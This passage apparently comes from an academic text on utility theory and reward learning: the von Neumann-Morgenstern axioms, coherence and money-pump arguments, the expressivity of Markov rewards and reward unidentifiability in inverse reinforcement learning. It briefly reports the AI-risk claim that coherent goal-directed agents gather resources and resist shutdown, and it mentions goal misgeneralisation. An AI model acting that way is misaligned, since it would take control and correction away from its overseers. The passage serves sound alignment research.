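In the 1940s, the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern worked out when preferences fit a utility function. Their theorem concerns preferences between *lotteries*, which yield outcomes with known probabilities. Suppose the outcomes are a coin, a gem and a key. We write $A \succsim B$ if the agent likes lottery $A$ at least as much as lottery $B$, and $A \sim B$ if it is indifferent between them. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, give the four axioms in this form:

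- Completeness: for any two lotteries, $A \succsim B$ or $B \succsim A$, or both.
- Transitivity: if $A \succsim B$ and $B \succsim C$, then $A \succsim C$.
- Independence: for any probability $p$ strictly between 0 and 1, $A \succsim B$ exactly when $pA + (1-p)C \succsim pB + (1-p)C$.
- Continuity: if $A \succsim B \succsim C$, then for some probability $p$ the agent is indifferent between $B$ and the mixture $pA + (1-p)C$.

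Completeness allows an agent to be indifferent between two options, but not to have no view about them. Independence means that mixing the same third option into two lotteries in the same proportion never reverses a preference. People often violate independence, as a test devised by the economist Maurice Allais shows. Many prefer a certain \$1 million to a gamble with an 89% chance of \$1 million, a 10% chance of \$5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. Many of the same people prefer a 10% chance of \$5 million to an 11% chance of \$1 million. The second pair of options is the first pair with an 89% chance of \$1 million removed from each option, so independence requires the same choice both times.

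The theorem is that preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if some utility function $u$ represents them, meaning that the agent prefers whichever lottery has the higher expected utility. We can find an agent's utilities by experiment. Suppose it prefers the coin to the gem and the gem to the key. We set the coin's utility at 1 and the key's at 0, then vary the odds in a lottery between the coin and the key until the agent is indifferent between the lottery and the gem. If that happens at a 70% chance of the coin and a 30% chance of the key, the gem's utility is 0.7. We can now predict choices the agent has never made. An even chance of the gem or the key has an expected utility of 0.35, so the agent should prefer a lottery with a 40% chance of the coin and a 60% chance of the key, whose expected utility is 0.40.

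The description is useful because of those predictions. Ten outcomes give 45 pairs to compare and infinitely many lotteries, and ten utilities are enough to predict the preferences among all of them. The theorem starts from preferences, but a trained agent gives us only a policy. To apply the theorem, we have to either treat the agent's choices as preferences or look for preferences inside the agent, and we also have to decide which options it was choosing between.

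### A utility function for any policy

Rohin Shah, the AI safety researcher who also led the study of goal misgeneralisation described above, has popularised a construction that makes this decision look worryingly easy. Let $h$ be the complete history of what an agent has observed and done so far. For any deterministic policy $\pi$, define

$$U(h,a) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } \pi \text{ takes action } a \text{ after history } h,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

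and add up these values over time. The policy collects 1 at every step, which is the most that any policy can collect, so it maximises $U$. This holds for the agent that walks right through the permeable wall, for a robot that twitches on the floor, and for a program that always picks whichever option comes first in the alphabet.

The construction needs a small change if the agent's actions can end the episode. Suppose a policy ends the episode by walking into a pit on its third step. It scores 3, while a policy that stepped around the pit and then followed the original policy for ten more steps would score 12. Giving every step after the first departure from the original policy a value of 0 fixes this. The construction also works for a policy that randomises if we assign 1 to every action it might take, although other policies then do equally well.

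We can't use this to predict what an agent will do next, because we had to know the policy before we could write down $U$. For any history where we don't know the policy's action, we don't know the utility either. Over 20 steps with two actions, there are about a million points at which an agent might have to choose, and the function needs a separate entry for each, so it is no longer a compact description like von Neumann and Morgenstern's. In a deterministic world, most of their axioms also have little effect. Each policy leads to one complete history, so we only need a ranking with the actual history at the top, and there are no lotteries for independence and continuity to constrain.

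### What makes the claim testable

An agent run in three mazes, each containing two objects, might take the coin over the gem in the first, the gem over the key in the second, and the key over the coin in the third.

| Maze contains | Agent takes | What a utility over objects needs | A utility over objects and menus that fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| coin and gem | coin | $U(\text{coin}) > U(\text{gem})$ | coin beside gem 1, gem beside coin 0 |
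| gem and key | gem | $U(\text{gem}) > U(\text{key})$ | gem beside key 1, key beside gem 0 |
| key and coin | key | $U(\text{key}) > U(\text{coin})$ | key beside coin 1, coin beside key 0 |

No utility function over objects fits the agent's choices, because the three inequalities together would make the coin's utility higher than itself. A utility function over pairs of object and menu (the set of objects on offer) does fit. It is more informative than Shah's construction, since it predicts that the agent will choose the coin over the gem whenever those are again the only two objects on offer. But it gives no prediction for a maze that contains all three objects. A utility function over objects would have been more useful, though easier to refute. After the first two mazes, it predicted that the agent would take the coin in the third, but the agent did not.

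The claim that an agent maximises a utility function therefore rules out some behaviour only if the utilities attach to outcomes, rather than to actions or whole histories, and the function stays the same across environments. If we could choose a new function for each maze, we could explain any choice between a key and a coin by saying that the agent preferred the object it took in that maze. We could also say that the CoinRun agent valued the coin in training and the end of the level afterwards, so no distribution shift could ever show it pursuing the wrong goal.

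Requiring a fixed utility function is not enough if the function can reward actions. A utility of 1 for every step to the right fits the "go right" agent in every corridor we could build, and a function that rewards the policy's own action in each state fits any deterministic policy whose action depends only on the current state. The function therefore has to stay fixed and also not reward actions. But the second requirement can exclude something an agent values, because an agent that refuses to lie may care about its own acts as such. We can let the function reward acts for an agent like that, but we then need other evidence that it cares about honesty and doesn't merely have a habit of giving certain answers.

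We also need evidence of what the agent believes, separate from the choice we are trying to explain. Suppose its utilities are 3 for the coin, 2 for the gem and 1 for the key. Taking the key in the last maze could still be the better choice if the agent believed that the coin lay behind a door that opens only a quarter of the time, and that it would otherwise get nothing, since going for the coin would then have an expected utility of 0.75. Almost any action maximises expected utility under some belief of this kind. The corridor agent that walks away from the coin could value the coin and expect to find it in cell 4. To check for such a belief, we might see whether the agent acts on it in other tasks, or look for it inside the network, as Mini and colleagues did when they found the channels that track the cheese.

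### Who decides what counts as the same outcome

Requiring a utility function to rank objects without their circumstances would be too strict. Someone who drinks coffee on quiet days and tea before meetings has reasonable preferences that a ranking of "coffee" and "tea" alone cannot express. But if we may always refine the description after seeing a choice, any policy can be described as maximising some utility function, as in Shah's construction.

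Suppose that in the last maze the coin was 14 steps away and the key only two. With a discount factor of 0.9 and the same utilities as before, reaching the coin is worth $3 \times 0.9^{13} = 0.76$ at the start and reaching the key is worth 0.9. The agent's choice now fits a stable ranking of the objects, provided that the outcome includes the time of arrival. Adding this detail is legitimate because it gives us a new prediction, that the agent should switch to the coin once the coin is 12 steps away or closer. Describing the outcome as "the coin, on a menu with the key" gives no prediction about distance. If we move the coin that close and the agent still takes the key, we should give up the distance explanation rather than add another detail to save it.

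An analyst can choose any level of detail that suits the purpose, as long as they choose it before the test and apply the same description to the new cases. A designer who asks whether an agent will keep fetching coins after deployment may want a coarse description, because a utility function that distinguishes coins by wall colour helps only if the designer knows in advance how wall colour matters.

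If we want to know why the agent acts as it does, which outcomes count as the same depends on the distinctions the agent itself makes. We can ask a person, such as Sen's dinner guest, about these distinctions. With a network, we can vary one feature at a time, such as the menu or the wall colour, and see whether its choice or internal valuation changes. This can show that the agent responds to the feature, but it does not by itself show that the feature is part of what the agent values, because the feature might affect its beliefs instead.

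### The coherence argument

Some writers on AI risk expect advanced systems to maximise expected utility whatever their training. The argument runs as follows:

1. If an agent's preferences violate the axioms, someone can exploit it, by offering trades that cost it something it values and gain it nothing.
2. A sufficiently capable agent avoids such losses.
3. So a sufficiently capable agent maximises expected utility.

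Many versions of the argument include the further claim that an agent whose policy can be described as maximising one utility function will pursue goals in the ordinary sense, and will therefore tend to gather resources and resist shutdown.

The standard illustration of the first premise is the *money pump*. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021) uses an agent that prefers an apple to a pear, a pear to a quince and a quince to an apple. The agent from the three mazes also has circular preferences. If it holds the gem, it will pay a cent to swap it for the coin, another to swap the coin for the key, and a third to swap the key for the gem, which leaves it with the gem it started with and three cents less.

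#### Are there theorems behind it?

The philosopher Elliott Thornley argued in 2023 that no theorem establishes the first premise, although people often write as if several do. The von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem links the axioms to a utility function and doesn't involve trades or losses. Leonard Savage's later theorem has the same form but derives an agent's probabilities as well as its utilities. *Dutch book* arguments show that an agent can face a certain loss, but they concern its degrees of belief and don't constrain its preferences. The *complete class theorem* connects avoiding dominated strategies (those that do worse than an alternative in some circumstances and better in none) to expected utility, but it assumes complete and transitive preferences.

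Shah replied that it is easy to prove a theorem of roughly the required kind. Suppose an agent has a definite price for every possible swap, and no series of swaps that ends where it began ever costs it money overall. Then its preferences cannot be cyclic, because cyclic preferences would expose it to a money pump. Thornley accepts this, but the result falls short of the premise because it rules out cycles without establishing the other axioms. It also assumes completeness, since an agent with a price for every swap already has complete preferences.

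Completeness is the weakest assumption. Suppose an agent has no preference between a coin and a gem. We can test whether it is indifferent by slightly improving one of them, for instance by adding a cent to the coin. An indifferent agent would then prefer the coin and the cent to the gem. If the agent still has no preference, it has a *preferential gap*, and its preferences are incomplete.

Such an agent seems open to exploitation. It prefers the coin to a scratched coin and has no preference between the gem and either coin. Suppose it can take the coin now or go on to a second choice between the gem and the scratched coin. It might go on, since the gem is not worse than the coin, and then take the scratched coin, since that is not worse than the gem. It would then have a scratched coin when it could have had an unscratched one.

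Thornley answers that the agent could follow a rule of never taking anything worse than an option it has already turned down. After passing up the perfect coin, it would take the gem rather than the scratched coin. This doesn't go against any of its preferences, because it did not prefer the scratched coin to the gem. Thornley shows that this holds in general for an agent that has transitive strict preferences, knows which offers are coming and can plan ahead. According to *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), Petersen has since turned this reply into a formal choice rule that protects agents with incomplete preferences from money pumps.

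The philosopher Johan Gustafsson is the main defender of the money pump argument, and his 2022 book contains its most extensive version. He first argues for completeness and then uses it to argue for the other axioms. He assumes that the rational choice at any point depends only on what the agent can still obtain, so a perfect coin that is no longer on offer gives the agent no reason to refuse a scratched one. Thornley can largely set this aside because he is asking what advanced systems will do, not what rationality requires of them. A system with a good memory could follow the rule whether or not doing so is rational.

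As a side effect of the rule, an agent that has turned down the perfect coin acts as though it preferred the gem to the scratched coin. As the agent turns down more options, the rule closes more gaps in its preferences, so after enough choices it could act much like an agent with complete preferences. Thornley's objection still succeeds against the claim that an agent needs complete preferences from the start to avoid exploitation.

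Even an agent that could complete its preferences might not find it worthwhile. Working out consistent values for everything takes computation, and *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* points out that maximising expected utility is not always the best use of limited resources. Gaps in preferences are also easy to miss in data. The people whose comparisons train language models must generally pick one of two answers, with no way to mark them as incomparable. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) argues that this forced choice can make a fully rational person look only partly rational. Someone with a gap between the coin and the gem might pick each half the time, and do the same after we add the cent. A model that assumes complete preferences would treat this as noise.

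#### Does maximising utility mean having goals?

Shah argues that we cannot infer whether a system will pursue goals from the fact that it maximises a utility function, because any policy maximises some utility function. This is as true of the twitching robot as of a chess program. We also cannot prove that the robot has lost anything, since its utility function may favour exactly the history that occurred. Similarly, a traveller who pays to fly to Paris and then pays to fly home ends up where they started with less money, but they have not fallen for a money pump, because they wanted the trip.

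Shah allows that advanced AI may well pursue goals, but the argument for this needs a separate, empirical premise that the system cares about outcomes. People may want systems that achieve things, and training that scores results may produce such systems, but neither of these follows from the mathematics of utility.

In *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (Grace, 2021), the AI researcher Katja Grace accepts that no behaviour is logically impossible for a coherent agent, but argues that coherence can still change which behaviours are likely. An agent's preferences may conflict even when an observer can describe its behaviour as coherent, and that conflict gives the agent a reason to change.

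Grace's example is an assistant program that buys someone a gym membership for \$5 a week. It upgrades to a \$7 membership with morning classes, then accepts a \$1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. It now pays \$6 for less access than it had at \$5. An observer could suppose that it wanted exactly this sequence of deals. But if the program wants its user to have money and a good membership, and weighs the two inconsistently from one deal to the next, it is losing what it values, and it or its makers have a reason to fix the inconsistency.

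The pressure towards coherence can act in three ways: an agent may revise its own preferences, developers or a training process may favour consistent agents, or consistent agents may outcompete the rest. Grace expects the resulting agent to resemble the original, with less conflict between its preferences. For example, an agent that is indifferent to buying a red ball at any price between ten and fifteen blue balls is more likely to settle on twelve than to start caring strongly about one particular sequence of purchases. The more coherent agent would waste less and pursue its aims more forcefully, so coherence would also push it, on average, towards having goals in Shah's ordinary sense.

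The strength of the pressure towards consistency is unknown. Grace observes that people still violate the axioms in Allais's test after hundreds of thousands of years. According to AI Impacts, before an agent changed itself, it would have to notice the inconsistency, stand to lose enough to care, respond to the loss by becoming consistent, and be able to alter its own preferences. The pressure also does not remove odd preferences that are consistent. An agent that values a red ball at fifteen blue balls on Tuesdays and ten on other days is coherent if it cares what day it is. Its owner, who would never trade thirteen blue balls for a red one, still has a reason to change it.

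Grace's reply refutes the claim that coherence has no bearing on behaviour, but it applies most clearly to agents that have preferences apart from their behaviour. If a trained policy has no such preferences, any pressure towards coherence has to come from outside the policy. Suppose training rewards our three-maze agent with 3 for a coin, 2 for a gem and 1 for a key. Each time it takes the key over the coin, it gets 2 less reward than it could have, and further training will tend to correct the choice. But if mazes with keys and coins first appear after a distribution shift, when the policy is frozen, no update will remove the cycle in its choices.

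### What a Markov reward can single out

Even if every policy maximises some utility function, reward functions are limited in which sets of policies they can pick out as optimal. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) imagine a designer, Alice, who conveys a task to a learning agent, Bob, by choosing a reward. The reward must be *Markov*, meaning it depends only on the current state, the action and perhaps the next state. One kind of task is a set of acceptable policies: every policy in the set should be optimal, and every other policy worse.

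Suppose Bob moves back and forth between two rooms, whatever he does, and each room has a left and a right lever. Alice will accept either lever as long as Bob uses the same one in both rooms. Let $x$ be the reward for Bob's lever in the first room and $y$ the reward for his lever in the second. With a discount factor of 0.9, a policy that starts in the first room has the value

$$V = \frac{x + 0.9\,y}{1 - 0.9^2}.$$

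The rewards from the two rooms simply add, so whatever rewards Alice chooses,

$$V(\text{left, left}) + V(\text{right, right}) = V(\text{left, right}) + V(\text{right, left}).$$

The two acceptable policies therefore cannot both be better than the two mixed ones. If both acceptable policies are optimal, the mixed ones must be optimal too, and the same reasoning covers more complicated environments. If "left, left" is optimal, left is an optimal action in each room, and if "right, right" is optimal, so is right. Whether an action is optimal in one state does not depend on which optimal action the agent takes in another, so any deterministic policy that takes an optimal action in every state is optimal. Abel and colleagues prove the result for the opposite task, using a different action in each state, and give "always move in the same direction" on a grid as another example.

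This limit does not apply to a single deterministic policy. If Alice wants only "left, left", she can reward each pull of a left lever with 1 and each pull of a right lever with 0. "Left, left" then has a value of 10, the mixed policies have about 5.3 and 4.7, and "right, right" has 0. Shah's construction works the same way, except that its reward depends on the whole history rather than the current state. Abel and colleagues describe a single deterministic policy that no reward can single out, but only because a second policy behaves identically, differing only in a state that neither ever reaches. No reward can single out a policy that randomises, because if pulling left 85% of the time is optimal, always pulling left is optimal too.

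The theorem is therefore no reason to doubt that a Markov reward can describe one trained agent. It matters to designers and anyone who wants one reward to describe several agents. If one agent always pulled left and another always pulled right, a reward that made both optimal would also make an agent that alternated between left and right optimal.

Abel and colleagues drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies in each of many small environments, typically with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some of the sets were impossible to express with a reward, and the share of such sets grew as the acceptable policies differed more from one another. They also give an efficient algorithm that finds a suitable reward or reports that none exists. They prove that some tasks have a suitable reward in each of several environments but no single reward that works in all of them. Alice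 may therefore need to know where Bob will act before she can write his reward.

Alice could also change the form of the instruction. If the state included the last lever Bob pulled, a reward of 1 for repeating it would make exactly the two acceptable patterns optimal. Miura (2023), in *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward*, shows that several rewards used together can pick out any non-degenerate set of deterministic policies. Another option is *linear temporal logic*, which states tasks as conditions such as "eventually reach the goal". *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) shows that it can express some orderings of policies that a Markov reward cannot. But when the policy and the environment are both deterministic, such a condition is either met or not, so it cannot rank three policies from best to worst.

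### When one reward is enough

These results bear on the *reward hypothesis*, which the computer scientist Richard Sutton put forward in 2004. It holds that we can think of all goals and purposes as maximising the expected sum of a single numerical reward. Bowling and colleagues set out exactly what this requires. If preferences between lotteries over histories satisfy the four von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms, a utility function over histories represents them, and we can define the reward for each step as the change in utility that step brings. But this reward may depend on everything that happened earlier, so an agent might need a perfect memory to compute it.

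A Markov reward requires a fifth axiom, *temporal γ-indifference*. Let $t$ be one step of experience, an observation and an action, and let $t \cdot A$ be the lottery $A$ with that step added at the beginning. For every step there must be a discount $\gamma(t)$ between 0 and 1 such that, for all $A$ and $B$,

$$\tfrac{1}{1+\gamma(t)}\,(t\cdot A) + \tfrac{\gamma(t)}{1+\gamma(t)}\,B \;\sim\; \tfrac{1}{1+\gamma(t)}\,(t\cdot B) + \tfrac{\gamma(t)}{1+\gamma(t)}\,A.$$

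In terms of utility, this means that

$$u(t\cdot A) - u(t\cdot B) = \gamma(t)\,[\,u(A) - u(B)\,].$$

Adding the same step in front of two futures may shrink the difference between them but must not reverse it. If one future is better than another by 4, it is still better by 3.6 after a step with a discount of 0.9. Bowling and colleagues prove that preferences satisfy all five axioms if and only if a Markov reward $r$ and a discount $\gamma$ exist with

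$$u(t\cdot h) = r(t) + \gamma(t)\,u(h).$$

The discount may differ from step to step, so the result covers tasks that end, tasks that continue with constant discounting, and tasks scored by average reward. Multiplying the reward by a positive number leaves the preferences unchanged, but adding a constant can change them, as it did in the corridor.

Alice's two-lever task violates the fifth axiom. In the second room, she prefers to pull left if she pulled left in the first, and right if she pulled right. Her earlier pull reverses her preference between the same two futures, which no discount allows. The policy that differs only in an unreachable state fails for another reason. Bowling and colleagues assume that policies with identical histories are equally good, so a preference between them does not count as a goal.

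*Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) accepts that this result settles the reward hypothesis as stated. The result establishes when a reward can express somebody's preferences, but what training will produce is a separate question, as the CoinRun agent showed.

Whether all reasonable goals satisfy the axioms is still open to dispute. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that writing down a reward function rules out goals that are incomparable, as justice and mercy might be, and goals that cannot be measured on a common scale. Limits on risk can also conflict with the axioms. Suppose a taxi company wants to maximise expected fares while keeping its expected safety score at or above zero. Plan A earns 2 with a safety score of 0, and plan B earns 10 with a score of −1. The company prefers plan A because only plan A meets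 the safety limit.

Now suppose a fair coin toss decides whether the company carries out its plan or keeps the taxis parked, which earns nothing and scores 1. Plan A then has expected fares of 1 and an expected score of 0.5, while plan B has expected fares of 5 and an expected score of 0. Both are acceptable, so the company prefers plan B. Mixing the same third option into both plans has reversed its preference, which violates independence. A single reward would have to give each point of safety a fixed value in fares, but the first choice requires that value to be above 8 and the second requires it to be below 8.

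## Why observed behaviour leaves the utility function open

Even if an agent satisfies the axioms and some reward function describes what it pursues, an observer may be unable to find that function by watching the agent. *Inverse reinforcement learning* is the attempt to infer a reward function from behaviour. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell, the computer scientists who formalised the problem in 2000, pointed out that any behaviour is optimal for a constant reward. If every step gives a reward of 0, every policy returns 0, so an agent that fetches the coin and an agent that paces up and down are both optimal. We can fit a constant reward to any policy without knowing anything about it, whereas the utility function that rewards a policy for each of its own actions has to be built from that policy.

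We can exclude constant rewards by requiring the reward to favour the observed behaviour over some alternative, but infinitely many other rewards remain. A quantity is *identifiable* from some kind of data if an unlimited supply of that data would determine it. Behaviour usually identifies a reward only in part, and how much this matters depends on what we want the reward for. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) lists the usual reasons for inferring a reward instead of copying a policy. A machine may need to outperform the person it learned from, to be interpretable, or to work in new environments. Ambiguity about the reward is most harmful when the machine must work in new environments.

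### Rewards that never disagree

Some ambiguity is harmless. Doubling every reward doubles every return, so the ranking of policies stays the same. *Potential shaping*, which Ng and colleagues introduced in 1999, is less obvious. It changes a reward function $R$ into

$$R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s),$$

where the potential $\Phi$ assigns a number to each state and is 0 wherever an episode ends. The agent gains a state's potential on arriving there and loses it on leaving. Over a whole episode these gains and losses cancel, apart from the potential of the starting state, so every return falls by the same amount, $\Phi(s_0)$.

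In the corridor with the coin in cell 4, suppose the potentials of cells 0 to 3 are their values, 7.29, 8.1, 9 and 10. The new reward for each step is then the critic's temporal-difference error, which from cell 2 is 0 for a step right and −1.71 for a step left. Taking the coin gives $10 + 0 - 10 = 0$, so the new reward gives nothing for the coin and penalises the agent for moving away from it. The new reward lowers every return from cell 2 by 9, so both rewards rank all policies identically. We cannot tell from the agent's behaviour whether it is seeking the coin or avoiding penalties.

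Moving the coin would not help either. With the coin in cell 0 and the same potentials for cells 1 to 3, the step from cell 2 to cell 1 still gives a reward of −1.71, but taking the coin then gives $10 - 8.1 = 1.9$. The return from fetching the coin is $-1.71 + 0.9 \times 1.9 = 0$, while the return from walking right is −9. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) prove that, for a fixed discount factor, two reward functions give the same ranking of all possible lotteries over histories exactly when they differ only by potential shaping and positive rescaling. This is the counterpart for rewards of the rule that a utility function is unique up to positive linear transformations.

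### Rewards that agree only in training

Kareem Amin and Satinder Singh named two kinds of ambiguity in 2016. *Representational* unidentifiability is ambiguity between reward functions that make the same behaviour optimal in every environment, such as a reward function and the same function multiplied by two. *Experimental* unidentifiability is ambiguity between reward functions that make the same behaviour optimal in the environments observed so far but could make different behaviour optimal elsewhere.

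Here is a small example of the experimental kind. An agent chooses between two actions. Action $a$ leads to end state $s_1$ or end state $s_2$ with equal chance, and action $b$ always gives a reward of 0.5. The agent chooses $a$. It might receive a reward of 1 in either end state, or it might receive 2 in $s_1$ and 0 in $s_2$. The average reward for $a$ is 1 in both cases, so no amount of observation in this environment can distinguish them. If the environment changes so that $a$ always leads to $s_2$, the reward for $a$ is still 1 in the first case but falls to 0 in the second, where $b$ becomes the better action.

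| Reward in $s_1$ and $s_2$ | Worth of $a$ in training | Worth of $a$ when it always leads to $s_2$ | Better action afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 1 | 1 | $a$ |
| 2 and 0 | 1 | 0 | $b$ |
| −8 and 10 | 1 | 10 | $a$ |

Any pair of rewards that adds up to 2 fits the training behaviour, and the worth of $a$ after the change can be any number. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) proves this in general. For any choice of expected rewards for the actions whose consequences have changed, some reward function produces exactly those values in the new environment and the same behaviour as the true reward in the old one. The data therefore do not constrain the learned reward wherever the dynamics have changed. The theorem covers any data computable from an agent's action values, including its best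 policy and its softmax choices.

Skalse and Abate show that if even a single state changes, the learned reward may be as far from the true one as two rewards can be on their scale for comparing reward functions. In their example, an agent on a slippery grid tries to move right and ends up directly right, diagonally up and right, or diagonally down and right with equal probability. One reward function might give 1 for each of these results, while another might give −1 for the direct move and 2 for each diagonal one. Both average 1, so if moves to the left have the opposite rewards, the agent heads right under either function. If the floor stops being slippery, only direct moves remain, and the agent goes left under the second function.

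These theorems allow rewards of any size. Suppose the chance of reaching $s_1$ rises only from 50% to 51%. A reward of −49 in $s_1$ and 51 in $s_2$ makes $a$ worth 1 before the change and 0 after it. But if all rewards lie between 0 and 2, $a$ must still be worth between 0.98 and 1.02 after the change, and it remains better than $b$. Limiting the size of rewards therefore protects against small shifts, but not against the change in the table, where the first two rewards are both within those limits.

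Skalse and colleagues point out that their strong result depends on letting the reward vary with the next state. If rewards could depend only on the current state and action, we could no longer move reward between the possible results of one step. But in our example, a similar ambiguity would appear one step later. The agent could receive 2 for any action in $s_1$ and 0 for any action in $s_2$, and its choice of $a$ would look the same as before.

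Rewards that differ only by shaping can lead to different choices when the discount factor changes. Suppose an agent can go straight to the end for a reward of 1, or go through a middle state that gives 0 on arrival and 2 on departure. With a discount factor of 0.9, the longer route is worth 1.8. Shaping with a potential of 100 in the middle state changes its two rewards to 90 and −98, and the longer route is still worth $90 - 0.9 \times 98 = 1.8$. With a discount factor of 0.95, the longer route is worth 1.9 under the original reward but −3.1 under the shaped one. If the original is the true reward and the agent has learned the shaped one, it will go straight to the end, which is the worse route under the true reward.

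### Separating goals from planning errors

So far the observer has known how the agent turns its reward into behaviour. But people forget things, plan only a few steps ahead and have biases, and trained networks make their own errors. Armstrong and Mindermann describe an agent by a reward function and a *planner*, any rule that takes a reward function and produces a policy. The observer sees only the policy and has to infer both the reward function and the planner from it.

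A sign error sent the Q-learning agent to the left-hand wall. That behaviour fits at least four accounts of the agent's utility function, and a machine trying to help it would act differently under each.

| What the agent wants | How it plans | How a helper would respond |
|---|---|---|
| the coin | chooses the action it rates worst | bring it the coin |
| to stay away from the coin | chooses well | keep the coin away |
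| nothing, since every reward is 0 | goes left whatever its reward | do nothing in particular |
| to step left, for its own sake | takes the action with the highest immediate reward | help it step left |

A planner, which turns a reward function into a policy, may ignore its input and always produce the same policy. Any policy could therefore have come from any reward function, so behaviour alone cannot rule out any reward function. Armstrong and Mindermann add, using a theorem about corrupted rewards by Tom Everitt and colleagues, that whatever a helper does, the true reward function could be one for which the helper's regret is at least half the maximum possible.

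Observing the agent in more environments need not remove this ambiguity. If we reverse both the reward and the planner's response to it, the two reversals cancel and the policy is the same in every environment. The reversed planner and reward still predict the agent's behaviour equally well if we use them together. The ambiguity becomes harmful when someone gives the inferred reward alone to a better planner, as a designer would if they wanted a machine to serve people's preferences more effectively than people do themselves.

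#### Why simplicity does not help

Scientists often choose between theories that fit the same data by preferring the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description of something. Running a planner on its reward produces the policy, so no pair of planner and reward can be much simpler than the policy itself. The last two accounts in the table come close to this minimum, because a few more lines turn a program for the policy into a planner that ignores its reward, or into a reward for each of the policy's own actions. Reversing the signs in any pair also takes only a few lines, so simplicity cannot separate a sensible account of someone's preferences from its exact opposite.

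A sensible account of a person's preferences and biases is probably much more complex than the simplest one that fits their behaviour. Psychologists have found that the last digits of people's social security numbers can affect how much they will pay for goods. A full account would need to specify how strong this bias is for each person and why it seems to affect chocolate more than wine. It would also depend on judgements about what is rational. People disagree about which answers to Allais's test are rational, and some change their minds after hearing an argument.

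This last step is a conjecture that the paper supports only with qualitative arguments. The comparison of lengths also depends on the programming language, since someone could design a language in which the sensible account is very short. And the shortest program for a policy may itself contain a planner and a reward. The shortest program that reproduces a chess engine's moves might well include the search procedure and the scores for winning and losing, because a list of moves for every position would be far longer. Simplicity could then help us find the right program, but we would still have to decide which part of it to call the goal.

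Editing an artificial agent's stored values can rule out some of the accounts in the table. In the agent with the sign error, raising an action's stored value makes the agent less likely to take that action. This distinguishes the first account from the third and fourth, which don't use stored action values. The impossibility result applies to observers who have only the policy.

### Adding assumptions about rationality

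Armstrong and Mindermann allow that people can infer preferences. People judge one another's aims and mistakes all the time, and their judgements often agree, so they must share assumptions that go beyond the behaviour they see. Armstrong and Mindermann call these *normative assumptions*. The usual one in inverse reinforcement learning is that the agent mostly does what is best for it, with some random error.

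Under the softmax rule, we can use the agent's errors to estimate how much better one action is than another. If the agent always stepped right in cell 2, we could infer only that right is better. Suppose instead that it steps right 85% of the time. If we know how the rule converts values into probabilities, the logarithm of the odds gives a gap of about 1.7, which matches the difference between the values of 9 and 7.29.

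A version of this model from economics is the subject of work by van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*. In their model, the agent maximises its reward plus a bonus for keeping its choices random, and the observer knows its discount factor. The observed policy then determines the reward up to a term of the shaping kind,

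$$r(a,s) = r_0(a,s) + c(s) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[\,c(s') \mid a,s\,],$$

where $r_0$ is the true reward and $c$ can be any function of the state. One member of this family is simply the logarithm of the policy, $\log \pi(a \mid s)$. It need not resemble the true reward, but in the observed environment it gives the same differences in value between policies. An analyst could therefore work out how much better or worse an alternative policy would be for the agent without ever finding the agent's reward.

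To single out one reward, the analyst must add a restriction, such as setting the reward of one action in each state to zero. This is reasonable if we know that the action earns nothing, as declining an offer might. If the zero is only a convention, the chosen reward works in the old environment but may fail in a new one. The expectation in the formula uses the old probabilities of the next state, so the extra terms no longer cancel once those probabilities change.

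An assumption about rationality can also be wrong. Skalse and Abate work out how much error the common assumptions tolerate when the environment stays the same. An observer who assumes softmax choice but misjudges how random the agent is still learns a reward that ranks all policies correctly. If the agent departs from the softmax rule in some other way, the ranking may be wrong, but the learned reward still identifies the best policies correctly as long as the agent takes each action at least occasionally and takes the best actions most often. The assumption of perfect optimality tolerates no error of either kind.

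Another approach is to learn the planner as well. Rohin Shah and colleagues tried this in 2019, and Skalse and Abate report that Shah's team ran into significant practical difficulties. One version starts from a planner that is close to rational and adjusts it to fit an agent with systematic biases. This still relies on a normative assumption, because the starting point leads the method to select one account of the agent over its reverse.

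### Watching the agent in several environments

If we can assume a planner, new environments become much more useful. Suppose we vary the reward for $b$ until the agent is indifferent between $a$ and $b$. That reward is the worth of $a$. If $a$ is worth 1 when it leads to $s_1$ half the time and otherwise to $s_2$, and 1.6 when it leads to $s_1$ 80% of the time, the rewards must be 2 in $s_1$ and 0 in $s_2$. We can then predict that the agent will choose $b$ over $a$ if $a$ always leads to $s_2$.

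The same approach helps with attitudes to risk. In *Learning Utilities from Demonstrations in Markov Decision Processes*, Lazzati and Metelli (2025) consider an agent that maximises the expected utility of its total reward, where the observer knows the reward but not the utility function. They expect most people to take a sure €50 over a gamble on €150 when they have earned nothing, but to accept the gamble when they already have €1,000. Standard inverse reinforcement learning assumes that past events do not affect the choice, so it can represent this pattern only if the agent's earnings are added to the state.

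Lazzati and Metelli prove that many utility functions can fit the same demonstrations but make different predictions when the dynamics or the rewards change. For example, an agent might choose an even chance of €100 over a sure €40. If we set the utility of €100 at 1 and the utility of nothing at 0, this choice shows only that the utility of €40 is below 0.5. If that utility is 0.4, the agent would prefer the sure €40 to a 30% chance of €100, but if it is 0.2, the agent would take the gamble. Watching the agent's choices at several odds narrows the range of possible utilities.

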